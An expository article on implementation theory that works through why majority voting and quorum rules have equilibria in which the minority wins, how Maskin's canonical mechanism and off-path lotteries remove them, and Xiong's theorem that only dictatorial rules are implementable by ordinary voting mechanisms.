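# Implementing Majority Rule in Nash Equilibrium with Lotteries off the Equilibrium Path

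## Majority voting and its unwanted equilibria

Majority voting is the usual way for a group to choose between two options. Each member votes for one, and the option with more votes wins. Kenneth May gave the rule strong theoretical support in 1952 by proving that it is the only two-option rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and never counts added support for an option against it. May's theorem takes the voters' preferences as given and does not address whether strategic voters will cast votes that reflect them.

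In implementation theory, economists start from a goal, such as "choose what the majority prefers", and look for rules under which self-interested people reach that goal whatever their preferences. Ordinary voting falls short because it has too many stable outcomes. In some of them, the option that most voters dislike wins, and no single voter can change the result. One remedy, which Kirneva and Nuñez (2023) developed for majority rule in *Designing binary social decisions*, is to hold a lottery between the two options when the voters fail to reach a settled result. If the designer arranges this well, the prospect of the lottery changes how people vote, so the lottery never takes place and the majority's option wins for certain. Economists already knew how to reach the same goal without lotteries, but only with constructions that are hard to use in practice, so the attraction of lotteries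 with two options is their simplicity.

### Five voters and two options

Suppose five voters face two options, *a* and *b*, and none is indifferent. Voters 1, 2 and 3 prefer *a*, and voters 4 and 5 prefer *b*. A *preference profile* lists every voter's ranking. A *social choice rule* assigns to each profile the option, or options, that the group ought to choose. Majority rule picks the option that at least three of the five voters prefer or, in general, that at least p + 1 out of n = 2p + 1 voters prefer. Here that is *a*, the majority option, and voters 1, 2 and 3 are the majority voters.

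In the simplest version of the theory, the voters know one another's preferences, but the person who designs the vote does not. She can only set up a *mechanism*, which consists of a set of messages for each voter and a rule that turns every combination of messages into an outcome. In an ordinary majority vote, the messages are "a" and "b", and the rule selects the alternative with more votes. Other mechanisms have richer messages or several rounds. To predict the outcome of a mechanism, economists usually look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of messages in which no voter can gain by changing only her own.

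Suppose everyone votes truthfully and *a* wins by three to two. If voter 1, 2 or 3 switched, *b* would win, which that voter likes less. Voters 4 and 5 prefer *b*, but a switch by either of them would only add to *a*'s lead. Truthful voting is therefore an equilibrium. One message *weakly dominates* another if it never does worse and sometimes does better, and a truthful vote weakly dominates an untruthful one for all five voters. Voter 1's vote, for example, changes the result only if the other four split two against two, and in that case voting for *a* gets her *a*.

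Now suppose all five vote for *b*. Option *b* wins by five to nil although three of the five prefer *a*. If any one of these three switches to *a*, *b* still wins by four to one. A voter is *pivotal* when her message changes the outcome, given the messages of the others, and here nobody is. Maniquet and Morelli (2013), in *Approval quorums dominate participation quorums*, state more generally that any combination of votes in which no voter is pivotal is an equilibrium, since no voter can profit by deviating. This holds whatever the voters prefer, so five to nil for *b* would be an equilibrium even if all five preferred *a*.

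The example is small enough to count every case. Five people can vote in 32 ways.

| Votes for *a* and *b* | Winner | Ways to vote | Equilibria among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 5 | *b* | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | *b* | 5 | 5 |
| 2 and 3 | *b* | 10 | 0 |
| 3 and 2 | *a* | 10 | 1 |
| 4 and 1 | *a* | 5 | 5 |
| 5 and 0 | *a* | 1 | 1 |

Thirteen of the 32 are equilibria, and *b* wins in six of those. A narrow win for *b* is never an equilibrium, because all three people who voted for *b* are pivotal and at least one of them prefers *a*. The bad equilibria survive because the margin is too wide for one person to change the result. With any odd number of voters, p + 2 votes for either option are enough for an equilibrium. Changing the threshold does not help. Xiong proved in *Designing (BREXIT) Referendum* (2016), published in a journal as *Designing referenda* (2021), that the problem extends to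 every deterministic ballot rule of the familiar kind except dictatorship.

### Bad equilibria in which every vote is sincere

The six equilibria that elect *b* look contrived because in each, at least two people who prefer *a* vote for *b*. If voters can abstain, the minority can win without anyone voting against their own preference.

Suppose voters 4 and 5 vote for *b*, voters 1, 2 and 3 abstain, and a coin decides ties. Then *b* wins two to nil. If voter 1 also voted, *b* would still win two to one, so she gains nothing by voting. Voters 4 and 5 already get the outcome they want, so this is an equilibrium. It requires only that each majority voter believes, correctly, that the others will stay at home, and it exists even when voting is costless and everyone understands the options. The same reasoning works in an electorate of any size, provided that everyone who votes is sincere and the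 minority's turnout exceeds the majority's by at least two. Kirneva and Nuñez write of "a plethora of equilibria" of this sort.

A participation quorum creates a different unwanted equilibrium. Many countries that hold referendums treat a vote for change as valid only if enough people take part, commonly half the electorate. Let *b* be the status quo and *a* a reform that passes only if at least four of the five voters vote and more of them vote for *a* than for *b*. Suppose voters 1, 2 and 3, who prefer *a*, vote for it, while voters 4 and 5, who prefer *b*, stay home. Turnout is three, so the vote is void and *b* stands. If voter 4 or voter 5 voted for *b*, the quorum would be met and *a* would pass by three to one. The majority voters can't change the outcome because they have already voted for *a*. This is therefore an equilibrium in which the minority again wins, even though every vote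 cast is sincere.

Maniquet and Morelli prove a version of this for large electorates of random size. Under a participation quorum, there is always an equilibrium in which every supporter of the status quo abstains. If the other supporters abstain, one more vote for the status quo cannot turn a defeat into a win, but it might make the referendum valid. They also find a less familiar failure, in which supporters of the status quo are the majority but all abstain for fear of completing the quorum, and the reformers reach it on their own. They think this is plausible mainly when the reformers are expected to clear the quorum by only a little.

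Their leading case is Italy, where in 2005 the Vatican and the Catholic bishops encouraged people to abstain from a referendum on stem-cell research and in vitro fertilisation. Turnout was about 25 per cent, and roughly 88 per cent of voters wanted to lift the limits on research. The case shows an organised minority, or perhaps a majority, using the quorum as the theory describes. It does not prove that most Italians wanted the reform, since the people who stayed away were not a random sample. *Referendums in Europe*, an analysis of the legal rules in European states, reports several examples in which opponents called for abstention "even if they are very much in the minority". A quorum can also defeat its own purpose by lowering turnout. In a model where groups mobilise their supporters, Herrera and Mattozzi, in *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda*, found cases in which expected turnout exceeds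 the quorum only if the law does not impose one.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *A referendum experiment with participation quorums*, Hizen (2015) put 78 students into groups of 13 and ran 20 rounds with each group. In every round each student had a 51 or 60 per cent chance (depending on the session) of belonging to side A and otherwise belonged to side B. She earned 200 yen if her side won, nothing if it lost and 100 yen if turnout fell short of the quorum. Voting was free. For quorums between 3 and 11 the theory allows several equilibria, including one where everyone votes, one where everyone abstains and two where only one side turns out. With quorums of up to five, nearly everybody voted. When the quorum rose to seven in the 60 per cent sessions, turnout on the smaller side dropped from between 70 and 90 per cent to between 10 and 30 per cent. The vote was void in 43 of the 120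 rounds, and 41 of those had a quorum of nine or more. The side with fewer members in the round won outright only three times, but this may understate the problem, because a void vote paid both sides equally in the experiment, whereas in most real referendums it leaves the status quo in place. On the other hand, each of 13 people in a classroom can expect to affect the result, and Hizen notes that abstention on the scale of a national electorate would need strong leadership or reliable expectations about what others will do.

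An approval quorum, a minimum number of votes in favour of the change, removes the incentive to abstain. Votes against the change do not count towards the quorum, as *Characterizing referenda with quorums via strategy proofness* explains, so a supporter of the status quo loses nothing by voting. But an approval quorum does not eliminate the unwanted equilibria, because if all five voters vote for *b* under an approval quorum of three, still nobody is pivotal.

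### Partial and full implementation

How much these unwanted equilibria matter depends on the standard a mechanism must meet. A mechanism *partially* implements a social choice rule if, at every preference profile, at least one equilibrium leads to an outcome that the rule prescribes. It *fully* implements the rule if, at every profile, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those that the rule prescribes. An ordinary majority vote partially implements majority rule, because truthful voting is always an equilibrium, but does not fully implement it, because of the six other entries in the table. Maniquet and Morelli justify the stricter standard by arguing that a designer who wants to avoid a wrong result has reason to choose rules that leave no bad equilibrium, if such rules exist.

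If people avoid weakly dominated messages, ordinary majority voting does everything a designer could want, as Xiong concedes. A voter who prefers *a* would then never vote for *b*, because voting for *a* can never hurt her and might help. The bad equilibria could therefore be dismissed as artefacts, but Xiong objects that the assumption is stronger than it looks. A voter can know that truthful voting is safe without guessing what others will do, but we need to assume more to predict that she will vote truthfully. If she expects *b* to win by a wide margin, voting for *b*, voting for *a* and staying at home are all equally good for her, so a rational voter might do any of them.

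Xiong then cites turnout, which was 62.5 per cent in the Greek bailout referendum of 2015 and 37.44 per cent in the Colombian peace referendum of 2016. Abstaining is weakly dominated in a majority vote without a quorum, just as voting for the wrong side is, yet millions of people abstained, probably because they did not expect to be pivotal. This is good evidence that people do not behave as the assumption requires, but weaker evidence for the equilibria at issue. Going to the polls takes time, and if voters mind losing it, abstaining is no longer weakly dominated and is the best choice for someone who expects to make no difference. Hizen's students, who saved nothing by abstaining, almost all voted when the quorum was low. If voters mind even slightly, the equilibria change too. Voters 4 and 5 would not turn out to lose by three to two, so truthful voting is no longer an equilibrium. Neither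 is the two-to-nil win for *b*, because either of its two voters could stay at home and *b* would still win. We also cannot tell from low turnout whether people who do vote would vote for the side they dislike.

A weaker assumption than that voters never cast dominated votes may also be enough to rule out the strangest cases. *Commitee decisions* shows that if committee members have a distaste for voting insincerely, however slight, sincere voting is the only equilibrium once the committee is large enough. That result is for a jury setting, where members share a goal and differ in their information, but similar reasoning applies to the five voters. If all of them are voting for *b*, voter 1 does not change the outcome by switching to *a*, so even a faint preference for honesty would make her switch. That preference would not make her vote in the abstention equilibrium, unless she also considers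 abstaining dishonest.

Others would say that majority voters could talk to one another. If 1, 2 and 3 agree to vote for *a*, they win, which rules out both the equilibrium where everyone votes *b* and the two-to-nil abstention equilibrium. This is a fair point about small committees, and about electorates with parties that tell their supporters what to do.

Neither reply rules out the quorum equilibrium. The majority voters are already voting together for *a*, but their three votes fall short of the quorum of four. Excluding weakly dominated messages does not help either. Voter 4's vote for *b* could help her only if *a* were ahead by exactly one vote with the quorum already met. That would require all four other voters to have voted, and four votes cannot split by a margin of one. Her vote for *b* can therefore hurt her but never help her, so abstaining weakly dominates it. Excluding weakly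 dominated messages thus selects the equilibrium in which the majority loses. The example is extreme. In larger electorates a vote for the status quo sometimes helps, and Maniquet and Morelli show only that abstaining is not weakly dominated. A designer could also drop the quorum, so the case for changing plain majority voting rests mostly on abstention and on how confident one is that voters will reach the good equilibrium unaided.

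### Lotteries, and why risk does not matter with two options

Every mechanism so far assigns a single option to each combination of votes, except when a coin breaks a tie. More generally, the designer can assign any *lottery* to any combination of messages. A lottery is a random draw that selects *a* with probability q and *b* with probability 1 − q, so choosing *a* for certain is the special case q = 1.

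To predict what voters will do, one has to know how they compare lotteries. Kirneva and Nuñez assume only that a voter prefers one lottery to another if the first *stochastically dominates* the second. That is, for every option x, the first gives her at least as high a chance of getting something she ranks at least as high as x, and for some x a higher chance. With two options, this means she wants her favourite to be more likely. Voter 1 prefers a 20 per cent chance of *a* to no chance, and a 21 per cent chance to a 20 per cent one.

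Attitudes to risk usually complicate such comparisons. Suppose there were a third option, *c*, which voter 1 ranks between *a* and *b*. Would she rather have *c* for certain or an even chance of *a* or *b*? Her ranking does not settle it; it depends on how strongly she feels and how much she minds a gamble. With only *a* and *b* there is no such middle option. If u(a) and u(b) are the values she puts on the two outcomes, her expected utility from a lottery is

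u(b) + q · [u(a) − u(b)],

and since the bracket is positive for anyone who prefers *a*, this rises with q whatever the two numbers are. A cautious voter and a gambler rank all lotteries between *a* and *b* in the same order. Xiong gets by with less still, assuming only that a voter likes her favourite for certain better than any lottery, and any lottery better than the other option for certain. A person who dislikes random decisions as such, and would accept *b* to avoid one, falls outside both assumptions.

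The remaining term is *off the equilibrium path*. The equilibrium path is what happens when everyone plays her equilibrium strategy, and anything that would happen only if someone deviated is off the path. The mechanism holds an off-equilibrium lottery only after messages that do not form an equilibrium. Voters who play an equilibrium never see this lottery, but it still affects them because it determines what each would get by deviating.

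When all five voters in the example vote for *b* under ordinary majority voting, voter 1's switch to *a* changes nothing. If four votes to one instead led to a lottery in which *a* had even a small chance, voter 1 would gain by switching, and "everyone votes *b*" would no longer be an equilibrium. *Strengthening incentives for truth-telling in Majority voting* (2026), the published version of Kirneva and Nuñez's work, describes the lotteries as enlarging the set of situations in which a voter is pivotal. Placing them is difficult because if voters could settle on four votes to one as an equilibrium, the lottery would actually take place, and *b* would usually win it.

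## What deterministic mechanisms can do: Maskin's theorem applied to majority rule

A designer can eliminate the equilibria that elect *b* without a lottery if she asks voters for more than a vote. *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (Maskin 1999, circulated since 1977) showed that if a social choice rule satisfies monotonicity and no-veto power, some deterministic mechanism fully implements it. Monotonicity is also necessary for full implementation. Majority rule with two options and no indifferent voters satisfies both conditions.

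### Monotonicity and no-veto power

For a voter i, an option x and a preference profile R, the *lower contour set* Lᵢ(x, R) contains every option that i ranks no higher than x, including x itself. If voter 1 prefers *a* to *b*, then L₁(*a*, R) = {*a*, *b*} and L₁(*b*, R) = {*b*}. If she prefers *b* to *a*, then L₁(*a*, R) = {*a*} and L₁(*b*, R) = {*a*, *b*}.

Let F(R) be the set of options that a social choice rule F prescribes at R. The rule is *Maskin monotonic* if, for every option x and all profiles R and R′,

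x ∈ F(R) and Lᵢ(x, R) ⊆ Lᵢ(x, R′) for every voter i together imply x ∈ F(R′).

The inclusion means that voter i still finds x at least as good at R′ as every option she found no better than x at R. If this holds for every voter, a monotonic rule that prescribes x at R must also prescribe it at R′. *No-veto power* requires that x ∈ F(R) whenever at least n − 1 voters rank x first, so one dissenter cannot block an option that everybody else likes best.

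Majority rule is monotonic. Suppose that *a* is the majority option at R, so that at least p + 1 voters prefer it. The lower contour set of *a* shrinks for a voter only if she switches from preferring *a* to preferring *b*. If it shrinks for nobody, everyone who preferred *a* still does, so *a* still has a majority. The same argument works for *b*. With two options and strict preferences, monotonicity is therefore very similar to May's requirement that added support never count against an option. Majority rule also satisfies no-veto power when n is at least 3, because an option that n − 1 = 2p voters rank first has a majority if 2p ≥ p + 1, or equivalently p ≥ 1.

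### Why monotonicity is necessary

No mechanism can fully implement a rule that violates monotonicity. Suppose that a mechanism fully implements F and that x ∈ F(R). Then some message profile m is an equilibrium at R and leads to x. Voter i's *attainable set* at m is the set of outcomes she can reach by changing only her own message. Since m is an equilibrium, this set contains nothing she ranks above x, so it lies inside Lᵢ(x, R).

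Now suppose preferences change to R′, with Lᵢ(x, R) ⊆ Lᵢ(x, R′) for every voter i. The designer cannot observe the change, so the mechanism and the attainable sets stay the same. Each voter's attainable set therefore lies inside Lᵢ(x, R′), and still nobody can gain by deviating. So m is also an equilibrium at R′, with outcome x. Under full implementation, x must then belong to F(R′), as monotonicity requires.

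By the same argument, an equilibrium that leads to x can stop being one after preferences change only if x has fallen in somebody's ranking. To remove a bad equilibrium, the designer therefore has to find that person and give them a way to object.

### Maskin's three rules

In Maskin's *canonical mechanism*, each voter announces an option, a complete preference profile and a whole number. Bochet (2006), in *Nash implementation with lottery mechanisms*, describes the outcome as follows.

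1. If all voters announce the same option x and the same profile R, and F prescribes x at R, then x wins.
2. If all voters but one do this, and the remaining voter j announces something else, then j gets the option she announces if it belongs to Lⱼ(x, R). Otherwise x wins.
3. In every other case, the voter who names the highest number gets the option she announces. If several voters tie for the highest number, the one who comes first in the numbering of the voters gets her way.

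Rule 2 treats the dissenter's message as an objection and tests it against the others' report about her. She gets her option only if, according to that report, she does not prefer it to x. If the report is true, she cannot gain by objecting.

In the five-voter example, the true profile R has voters 1, 2 and 3 preferring *a* and voters 4 and 5 preferring *b*. If all five announce *a* and R, rule 1 applies and *a* wins. Voters 1, 2 and 3 get the outcome they prefer. Voter 4 could ask for *b*, but the others have correctly reported that she prefers it, so L₄(*a*, R) = {*a*} does not contain *b* and her objection fails. Voter 5's objection would fail for the same reason, so these announcements form an equilibrium.

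Suppose instead that all five announce *b* together with a false profile S, in which voters 1, 4 and 5 prefer *b* and voters 2 and 3 prefer *a*. The majority option at S is *b*, so *b* wins under rule 1. But voter 1 is a false supporter, since S lists her as preferring *b* when she prefers *a*. If she announces *a* instead, rule 2 applies, and she gets *a* because L₁(*b*, S) = {*a*, *b*} contains it. These messages are therefore not an equilibrium. Voters 2 and 3 also prefer *a*, but they could not get it by objecting, because S lists their preferences correctly and so L₂(*b*, S) and L₃(*b*, S) contain only *b*.

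A false claim that *b* has a majority must name at least p + 1 supporters of *b*. If the true majority option is *a*, at most p voters prefer *b*, so at least one of those named really prefers *a*. In the example, *b* has a majority in 16 of the 32 possible profiles. Three of these contain one false supporter, nine contain two, and four contain three (voters 1, 2 and 3). For social choice rules in general, monotonicity replaces this counting argument. If F prescribes x at the announced profile but not at the true one, then some voter really prefers another option to x, although the announced profile has her ranking that option no higher than x. Rule 2 allows her to claim it.

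Unwanted equilibria could still arise under rules 2 and 3. When rule 2 applies, four voters agree and one dissents. Any of the four could trigger rule 3 by announcing something different from everyone else, and get her favourite by naming the highest number. In equilibrium all four must therefore already have their favourite, which F prescribes by no-veto power. When rule 3 applies, any voter can outbid the rest, so in equilibrium all five must have their favourite. Neither can happen if the voters are split three to two. As Bochet notes, only the argument about rule 2 needs no-veto power in full, and off-equilibrium lotteries remove even that need, though majority rule satisfies the condition anyway.

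With a three-to-two split, the only equilibria are those in which all five voters announce *a* and the true profile. They can announce any numbers, because rule 1 ignores them. Ordinary majority voting had 13 equilibria in the same example, and *a* lost in six of them. If four voters preferred *a*, Maskin's mechanism would also have equilibria in which everyone announces a slightly false profile, such as one that lists only three of the four as preferring *a*, but *a* would still win in all of them.

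Majority rule is therefore fully implementable without lotteries when there are two options, strict preferences and an odd number of voters (at least three). Maskin and Sjostrom (2002) state this in *Implementation Theory* as a direct application of the theorem. Voters here report on one another's preferences as well as naming an option, so the result is consistent with Xiong's finding that no ordinary ballot rule except dictatorship works.

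### What the mechanism asks of voters

The mechanism requires voters to know a lot about each other. Each voter has to announce the preferences of the whole electorate, and in equilibrium the announcements have to match. Members of a small committee who have argued about a question for weeks might manage this. But with 101 voters there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ possible preference profiles, and nobody knows which is correct. Maskin and Sjostrom report a result by Saijo that each voter need only announce her own ranking and that of one neighbour, so with two options she has four possible reports on preferences. She must still know what her neighbour wants, and the designer must still decide what to do when the reports conflict.

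A minority can also easily disrupt the mechanism. If the other four voters announce *a* and the true profile, voter 4 gets *a* whatever she does, so she loses nothing by refusing to agree. The same is true of voter 5. If both refuse and ask for *b*, only three voters agree, rule 3 applies, and *b* wins if either of the two has named the highest number. The theorem allows this because it covers only deviations by a single voter. Maskin's mechanism removes the unwanted equilibria of an ordinary majority vote, but truthful voting in that vote is harder to disrupt, because voters 4 and 5 cannot change the result even if they act together.

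### The integer game

Theorists call the contest under rule 3 an *integer game*. It removes unwanted equilibria because, when two voters want different options, one of them would always rather have named a higher number. If voter 4 wins by naming 7, voter 1 would rather have named 8, and then voter 4 would rather have named 9, and so on without end, since there is no largest number.

That is convenient for the proof, but it is an odd way to rule out bad behaviour. When a designer removes an equilibrium by giving someone a profitable deviation, one can usually trace where the deviation leads. In the integer game the deviations lead to no particular outcome, and the theory gives no account of what people would do if they found themselves playing it. A voter who knows the others' numbers has a best reply, which is any higher number. If she is unsure what they will name and can put no upper limit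 on it, she has no best reply, because for any number she considers, some larger number would win more often.

Jackson (1992), in *Implementation in Undominated Strategies*, made the best-known complaint about such devices. The paper examines what a designer can achieve if voters avoid weakly dominated messages but are otherwise unpredictable. If any mechanism is allowed, she can implement practically any social choice rule. Jackson traced this suspiciously permissive result to mechanisms with "questionable features", in particular a reward for naming the highest integer, and called such constructions "tail-chasing". In such a mechanism, one message may be dominated by a second, the second by a third, and so on forever, so a voter who avoids dominated messages has nothing to send. Jackson's remedy was to require mechanisms to be *bounded*, meaning that every dominated message is dominated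 by an undominated one.

The restriction to bounded mechanisms matters a great deal for social choice rules that prescribe a single option. Jackson showed that a bounded mechanism can implement such a rule in undominated strategies only if the rule is strategy-proof, meaning that no voter could ever gain by misreporting her preferences. Majority rule with two options is strategy-proof, and ordinary majority voting is a bounded mechanism that implements it in undominated strategies. The result does not show that Nash implementation of majority rule needs an integer game. The last part of the paper gives only a preliminary treatment of Nash equilibrium.

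Kartik, Tercieux and Holden call integer games and tail-chasing mechanisms "unappealing for well-known reasons", citing Jackson. They add that economists had used such mechanisms in every proof that monotonicity, along with some mild conditions, is sufficient for implementation in general environments.

### The modulo game and its mixed equilibria

The infinite set of numbers is easy to avoid. In the version of the canonical mechanism that Maskin and Sjostrom use to prove the theorem, each voter names a number from 1 to n. When rule 3 applies, the designer divides the sum of the numbers by n, and the voter whose label equals the remainder gets her way (a remainder of zero stands for voter n). This is a *modulo game*. If the five voters name 2, 5, 1, 4 and 3, the sum is 15, the remainder is zero and voter 5 decides. Voter 1 would rather decide herself, and she can by naming 3 instead of 2,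 which raises the sum to 16 and leaves a remainder of 1.

Given the others' numbers, every voter can choose a number that makes her the winner. As long as nobody randomises, the modulo game can therefore replace the integer game in the proof, and it needs only finitely many messages.

It fails once voters may randomise, that is, choose their messages by chance. In a *mixed* equilibrium, no voter can gain by changing the probabilities of her messages. Suppose voters 1, 2 and 3 announce *a* and the true profile, while voters 4 and 5 both announce *b* and some other profile. Each voter draws a number from 1 to 5 at random, with equal probabilities. Only three voters agree, so rule 3 applies. Whatever number voter 1 names, the remainder is equally likely to take any of its five values, because the other four numbers are random. She decides the result with probability one fifth and cannot improve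 on that, and the same holds for everyone else.

The voters also cannot gain by changing the rest of their messages. If voter 1 announced *b* instead of *a*, she would make *b* more likely, which she does not want. If voter 4 announced *a* and the true profile, four voters would agree, rule 2 would apply to voter 5, and *a* would win for certain, which is worse for voter 4. This is therefore an equilibrium, and *b* wins with probability 2/5. With p + 1 voters against p, and p at least 2, the same construction gives the minority's option a chance of p/(2p + 1), which is 40 per cent with five voters and 49.5 per cent with 101.

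This equilibrium is plausible. The majority voters tell the truth, and the minority voters refuse to agree because agreement would leave them no chance of winning. It is also sensible for voters to draw numbers at random, since being predictable would help their opponents. The finite mechanism thus removes the equilibria in which *b* wins for certain but introduces one in which, in a large electorate, each alternative wins with probability close to one half.

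Mixed strategies can also cause problems under rule 2. As Maskin and Sjostrom explain, a voter who wants to start the contest under rule 3 cannot be sure of doing so if the others are randomising. Their messages may happen to agree, and then hers counts as a lone objection and may leave her worse off than if she had agreed with them. She may therefore decide not to try, even though she dislikes the likely result.

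Maskin's repair lets her plan for this. Besides an option, a profile and a number, each voter submits a list of what she would ask for against each consensus the others might reach, chosen from the options that rule 2 would allow her. If the others agree and all name the number 1, while she names a higher number, she gets the item on her list for that consensus. If there is no such agreement, the highest number wins. She then risks nothing by listing her best permitted option in every case and naming a number larger than any the others might name. Given monotonicity and no-veto power, every outcome that can occur in a mixed equilibrium of this mechanism is one the rule prescribes. But the argument works only if she can always name a larger number, so the repair brings back the infinite set of messages, and none of these versions of the mechanism has both finitely many messages and protection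 against mixed equilibria.

### How theorists have defended these devices

Maskin and Sjostrom's main defence of the canonical mechanism is that nobody proposes to use it. They argue that its purpose is to establish which rules are implementable at all, and they write that such mechanisms "are not intended to be 'realistic'" and that in applications one would look for much simpler ones. This is a good answer to the complaint that the proof is unnatural, but a committee that wants to implement majority rule still needs a mechanism it could use.

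Maskin (2011), in *Nash equilibrium and mechanism design*, defends the use of Nash equilibrium more broadly, arguing that its main drawbacks are "far less troublesome" in mechanism design than in most other applications of game theory. One drawback, that the theory does not determine which of several equilibria will occur, is harmless under full implementation. This defence does not help if voters 4 and 5 refuse to agree and everyone ends up in the integer game, which has no equilibrium.

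Other theorists accept finite mechanisms and argue that the remaining bad mixed equilibria are not a concern, because people will not settle on something they would all like to leave. *Compellingness in Nash Implementation* calls a mixed equilibrium "uncompelling" if its outcome is strictly worse for everyone than what the social choice rule prescribes. Under a condition on the environment and the rule, the paper constructs a finite mechanism, without integer games, in which every mixed equilibrium either agrees with the rule or is uncompelling. This defence fails with two options and a divided electorate. Voters 4 and 5 prefer any chance of *b* to *a* for certain, so a mixed equilibrium in which *b* sometimes wins is never uncompelling.

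Lotteries offer a way around these difficulties. In *Legitimacy of collective decisions*, Kirneva and Nuñez (2023) describe their finite mechanism, in which voters also nominate one another, as the first simultaneous mechanism other than an integer game to implement majority rule in Nash equilibrium. This is true only if the modulo game counts as a kind of integer game.

### What happens when some voters are indifferent

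So far every voter has strictly preferred one option. If voters can be indifferent, majority rule is no longer monotonic, so by the necessity argument no mechanism can fully implement it.

Suppose, as before, that voters 1, 2 and 3 prefer *a* and voters 4 and 5 prefer *b*, so majority rule prescribes *a*. If voters 1, 2 and 3 become indifferent while the other two still prefer *b*, no voter's lower contour set at *a* shrinks. It remains {*a*, *b*} for voters 1, 2 and 3, because an indifferent voter finds *b* no better than *a*, and it remains {*a*} for voters 4 and 5. A monotonic rule must therefore still prescribe *a*. But two voters now prefer *b* and nobody prefers *a*, so a rule that compares the numbers on each side prescribes *b* alone.

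In the canonical mechanism, all five voters announcing *a* and the original profile is still an equilibrium after the change in preferences. Voters 1, 2 and 3 could object and obtain *b*, but they are now indifferent between the two. Voters 4 and 5 prefer *b*, but the announced profile describes them correctly, so their objections fail under rule 2. Off-equilibrium lotteries would not remove this equilibrium either. At the original profile, voters 4 and 5 must have had no deviation that gave *b* any chance, or *a* would not have been an equilibrium outcome. Voters 1, 2 and 3 have no reason to deviate to a lottery between two options they like equally.

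Maskin and Sjostrom give a more general version of this argument, which goes back to Hurwicz and Schmeidler. If every pattern of indifference is possible, no monotonic rule can always avoid options that are worse for somebody and better for nobody. In the example, *a* is such an option once voters 1, 2 and 3 become indifferent.

The *minimal monotonic extension* of a rule that is not monotonic is the smallest monotonic rule that prescribes everything the original does. With two options, *relative* majority rule ignores indifferent voters and prescribes the option that more of the remaining voters prefer, or both options if there is a tie. In *Nash implementation of the majority rule*, Sanver (2006) proved that the smallest Nash-implementable extension of relative majority rule is *absolute* majority rule, which excludes an option only if more than half of all voters, including the indifferent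 ones, prefer the other.

The definition of monotonicity shows why. At a given profile, *a* must be among the prescribed options if relative majority rule prescribes *a* at some other profile and *a* does not fall in any voter's ranking in moving from that profile to the given one. In the most favourable such profile for *a*, every indifferent voter becomes a supporter of *a* and the other voters keep their preferences. At that profile, *a* loses only if more than half the electorate prefers *b*. For five voters, the two rules compare as follows.

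| Prefer *a* | Prefer *b* | Indifferent | Relative majority | Absolute majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | *a* | *a* |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | *a* | *a* or *b* |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | *a* or *b* | *a* or *b* |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | *b* | *b* |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | *b* | *a* or *b* |

The two rules agree when nobody is indifferent. When many people are indifferent, absolute majority rule often permits both options, and a mechanism that fully implements it must have an equilibrium for each. In the last row, one of these equilibria elects *a*, which nobody prefers. This hardly matters for a committee whose members all have a view, since even a very slight preference counts as strict. In a referendum where half the public is indifferent, it would leave the designer with little control over the result.

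Another approach is to relax the definition of implementation instead of extending the rule. Sanver (2006), in *Nash implementing non-monotonic social choice rules by awards*, uses a slightly more general notion, implementation by awards. The necessary and sufficient condition for this kind of implementation is weaker than monotonicity, and majority rule satisfies it.

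## Why no ordinary ballot rule implements majority rule

Maskin's mechanism removes the bad equilibria, but voters would not recognise it as a vote. Xiong asked whether something closer to a normal referendum could do the same, perhaps by changing the threshold, the weight of each vote or the effect of abstaining. None of these changes is enough to implement majority rule, because as long as people can simply vote for an option, and a vote never hurts the option it supports, a deterministic mechanism can fully implement only dictatorial rules in Nash equilibrium.

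### What counts as a voting mechanism

In Xiong's definition, a *voting mechanism* gives each voter i a finite set of messages that includes "a" and "b". It assigns an option g(s) to every combination of messages s, and it satisfies *voting monotonicity*:

if g(s) = x, then g(x, s₋ᵢ) = x, for every voter i and either option x.

Here (x, s₋ᵢ) is the combination in which voter i votes for x and everyone else sends the same message as in s. Under this condition, the winner still wins if a voter switches to voting for it. The condition resembles Maskin monotonicity, but it restricts the mechanism and concerns messages rather than restricting the social choice rule and concerning true preferences.

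The definition is broad. A ballot may offer any messages besides the two votes, such as abstaining. Some votes may count for more than others, and a reform may need two thirds of the votes to pass. Kirneva and Nuñez point out that the definition also covers schemes in which people delegate their votes. Xiong describes it as a generalisation of all existing voting rules. That is a slight overstatement, because a participation quorum can violate voting monotonicity. In the earlier quorum example, *b* stood while voters 4 and 5 stayed at home, and one extra vote for *b* would have let *a* pass. That quorum still doesn't help a designer, because everyone voting for *b* is an equilibrium whatever the voters prefer.

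A voter is a *dictator* if the social choice rule prescribes her favourite at every preference profile that the designer considers possible. Whether a rule has a dictator can depend on what the designer already knows. Suppose there are three voters, and the designer knows that voter 1 prefers *a* and voter 2 prefers *b*. Majority rule then always selects voter 3's favourite, so she is a dictator, and the designer can simply ask her. If all eight profiles are possible, majority rule has no dictator.

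### The theorem and its proof

Take any social choice rule that prescribes *a* at some possible profiles and *b* at the others. Xiong proved that a voting mechanism can fully implement this rule in Nash equilibrium if and only if the rule is dictatorial. If there is a dictator, the designer can let her decide alone. To prove the converse, suppose that some voting mechanism implements the rule.

1. The rule prescribes *a* at some profile, so some combination of messages leads to *a*. Switch the voters to "a" one at a time. By voting monotonicity *a* keeps winning, so it wins when everyone votes for it. Likewise, *b* wins when everyone votes for *b*.
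2. At some other profile the rule prescribes *b*. Everyone voting for *a* must not be an equilibrium there, so some voter j can make *b* win by changing her message. By voting monotonicity, a plain vote for *b* would also do it. In the same way, there is a voter h who can make *a* win by voting for it when everyone else votes for *b*.
3. These must be the same person. Suppose instead that j is voter 1 and h is voter 2. Voter 1 can make *b* win when everyone else votes for *a*. If all the others except voter 2 then join her, *b* still wins. But now voter 2 is alone in voting for *a*, and by step 2 *a* should win.
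4. Voter j therefore decides every case. If she voted for *b* and *a* won, *a* would still win after everyone else switched to *a*, which contradicts step 2. So *b* wins whenever she votes for it, and the same is true of *a*. She gets her favourite in every equilibrium, and the rule must prescribe it at every possible profile.

Ordinary majority voting among three people passes step 1 but fails step 2, because if one person departs from a unanimous vote, the other two still form a majority. Suppose the designer tries to fix this by letting voter 1 overturn a unanimous vote for *a*. Then *b* wins when voter 1 alone votes for it and, by voting monotonicity, whenever she votes for it. Somebody must also be able to overturn a unanimous vote for *b*. Voters 2 and 3 cannot, because voter 1 would still be voting for *b*, so *b* would still win. Voter 1 must therefore have this power too, which means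 she decides the outcome for all eight combinations of votes.

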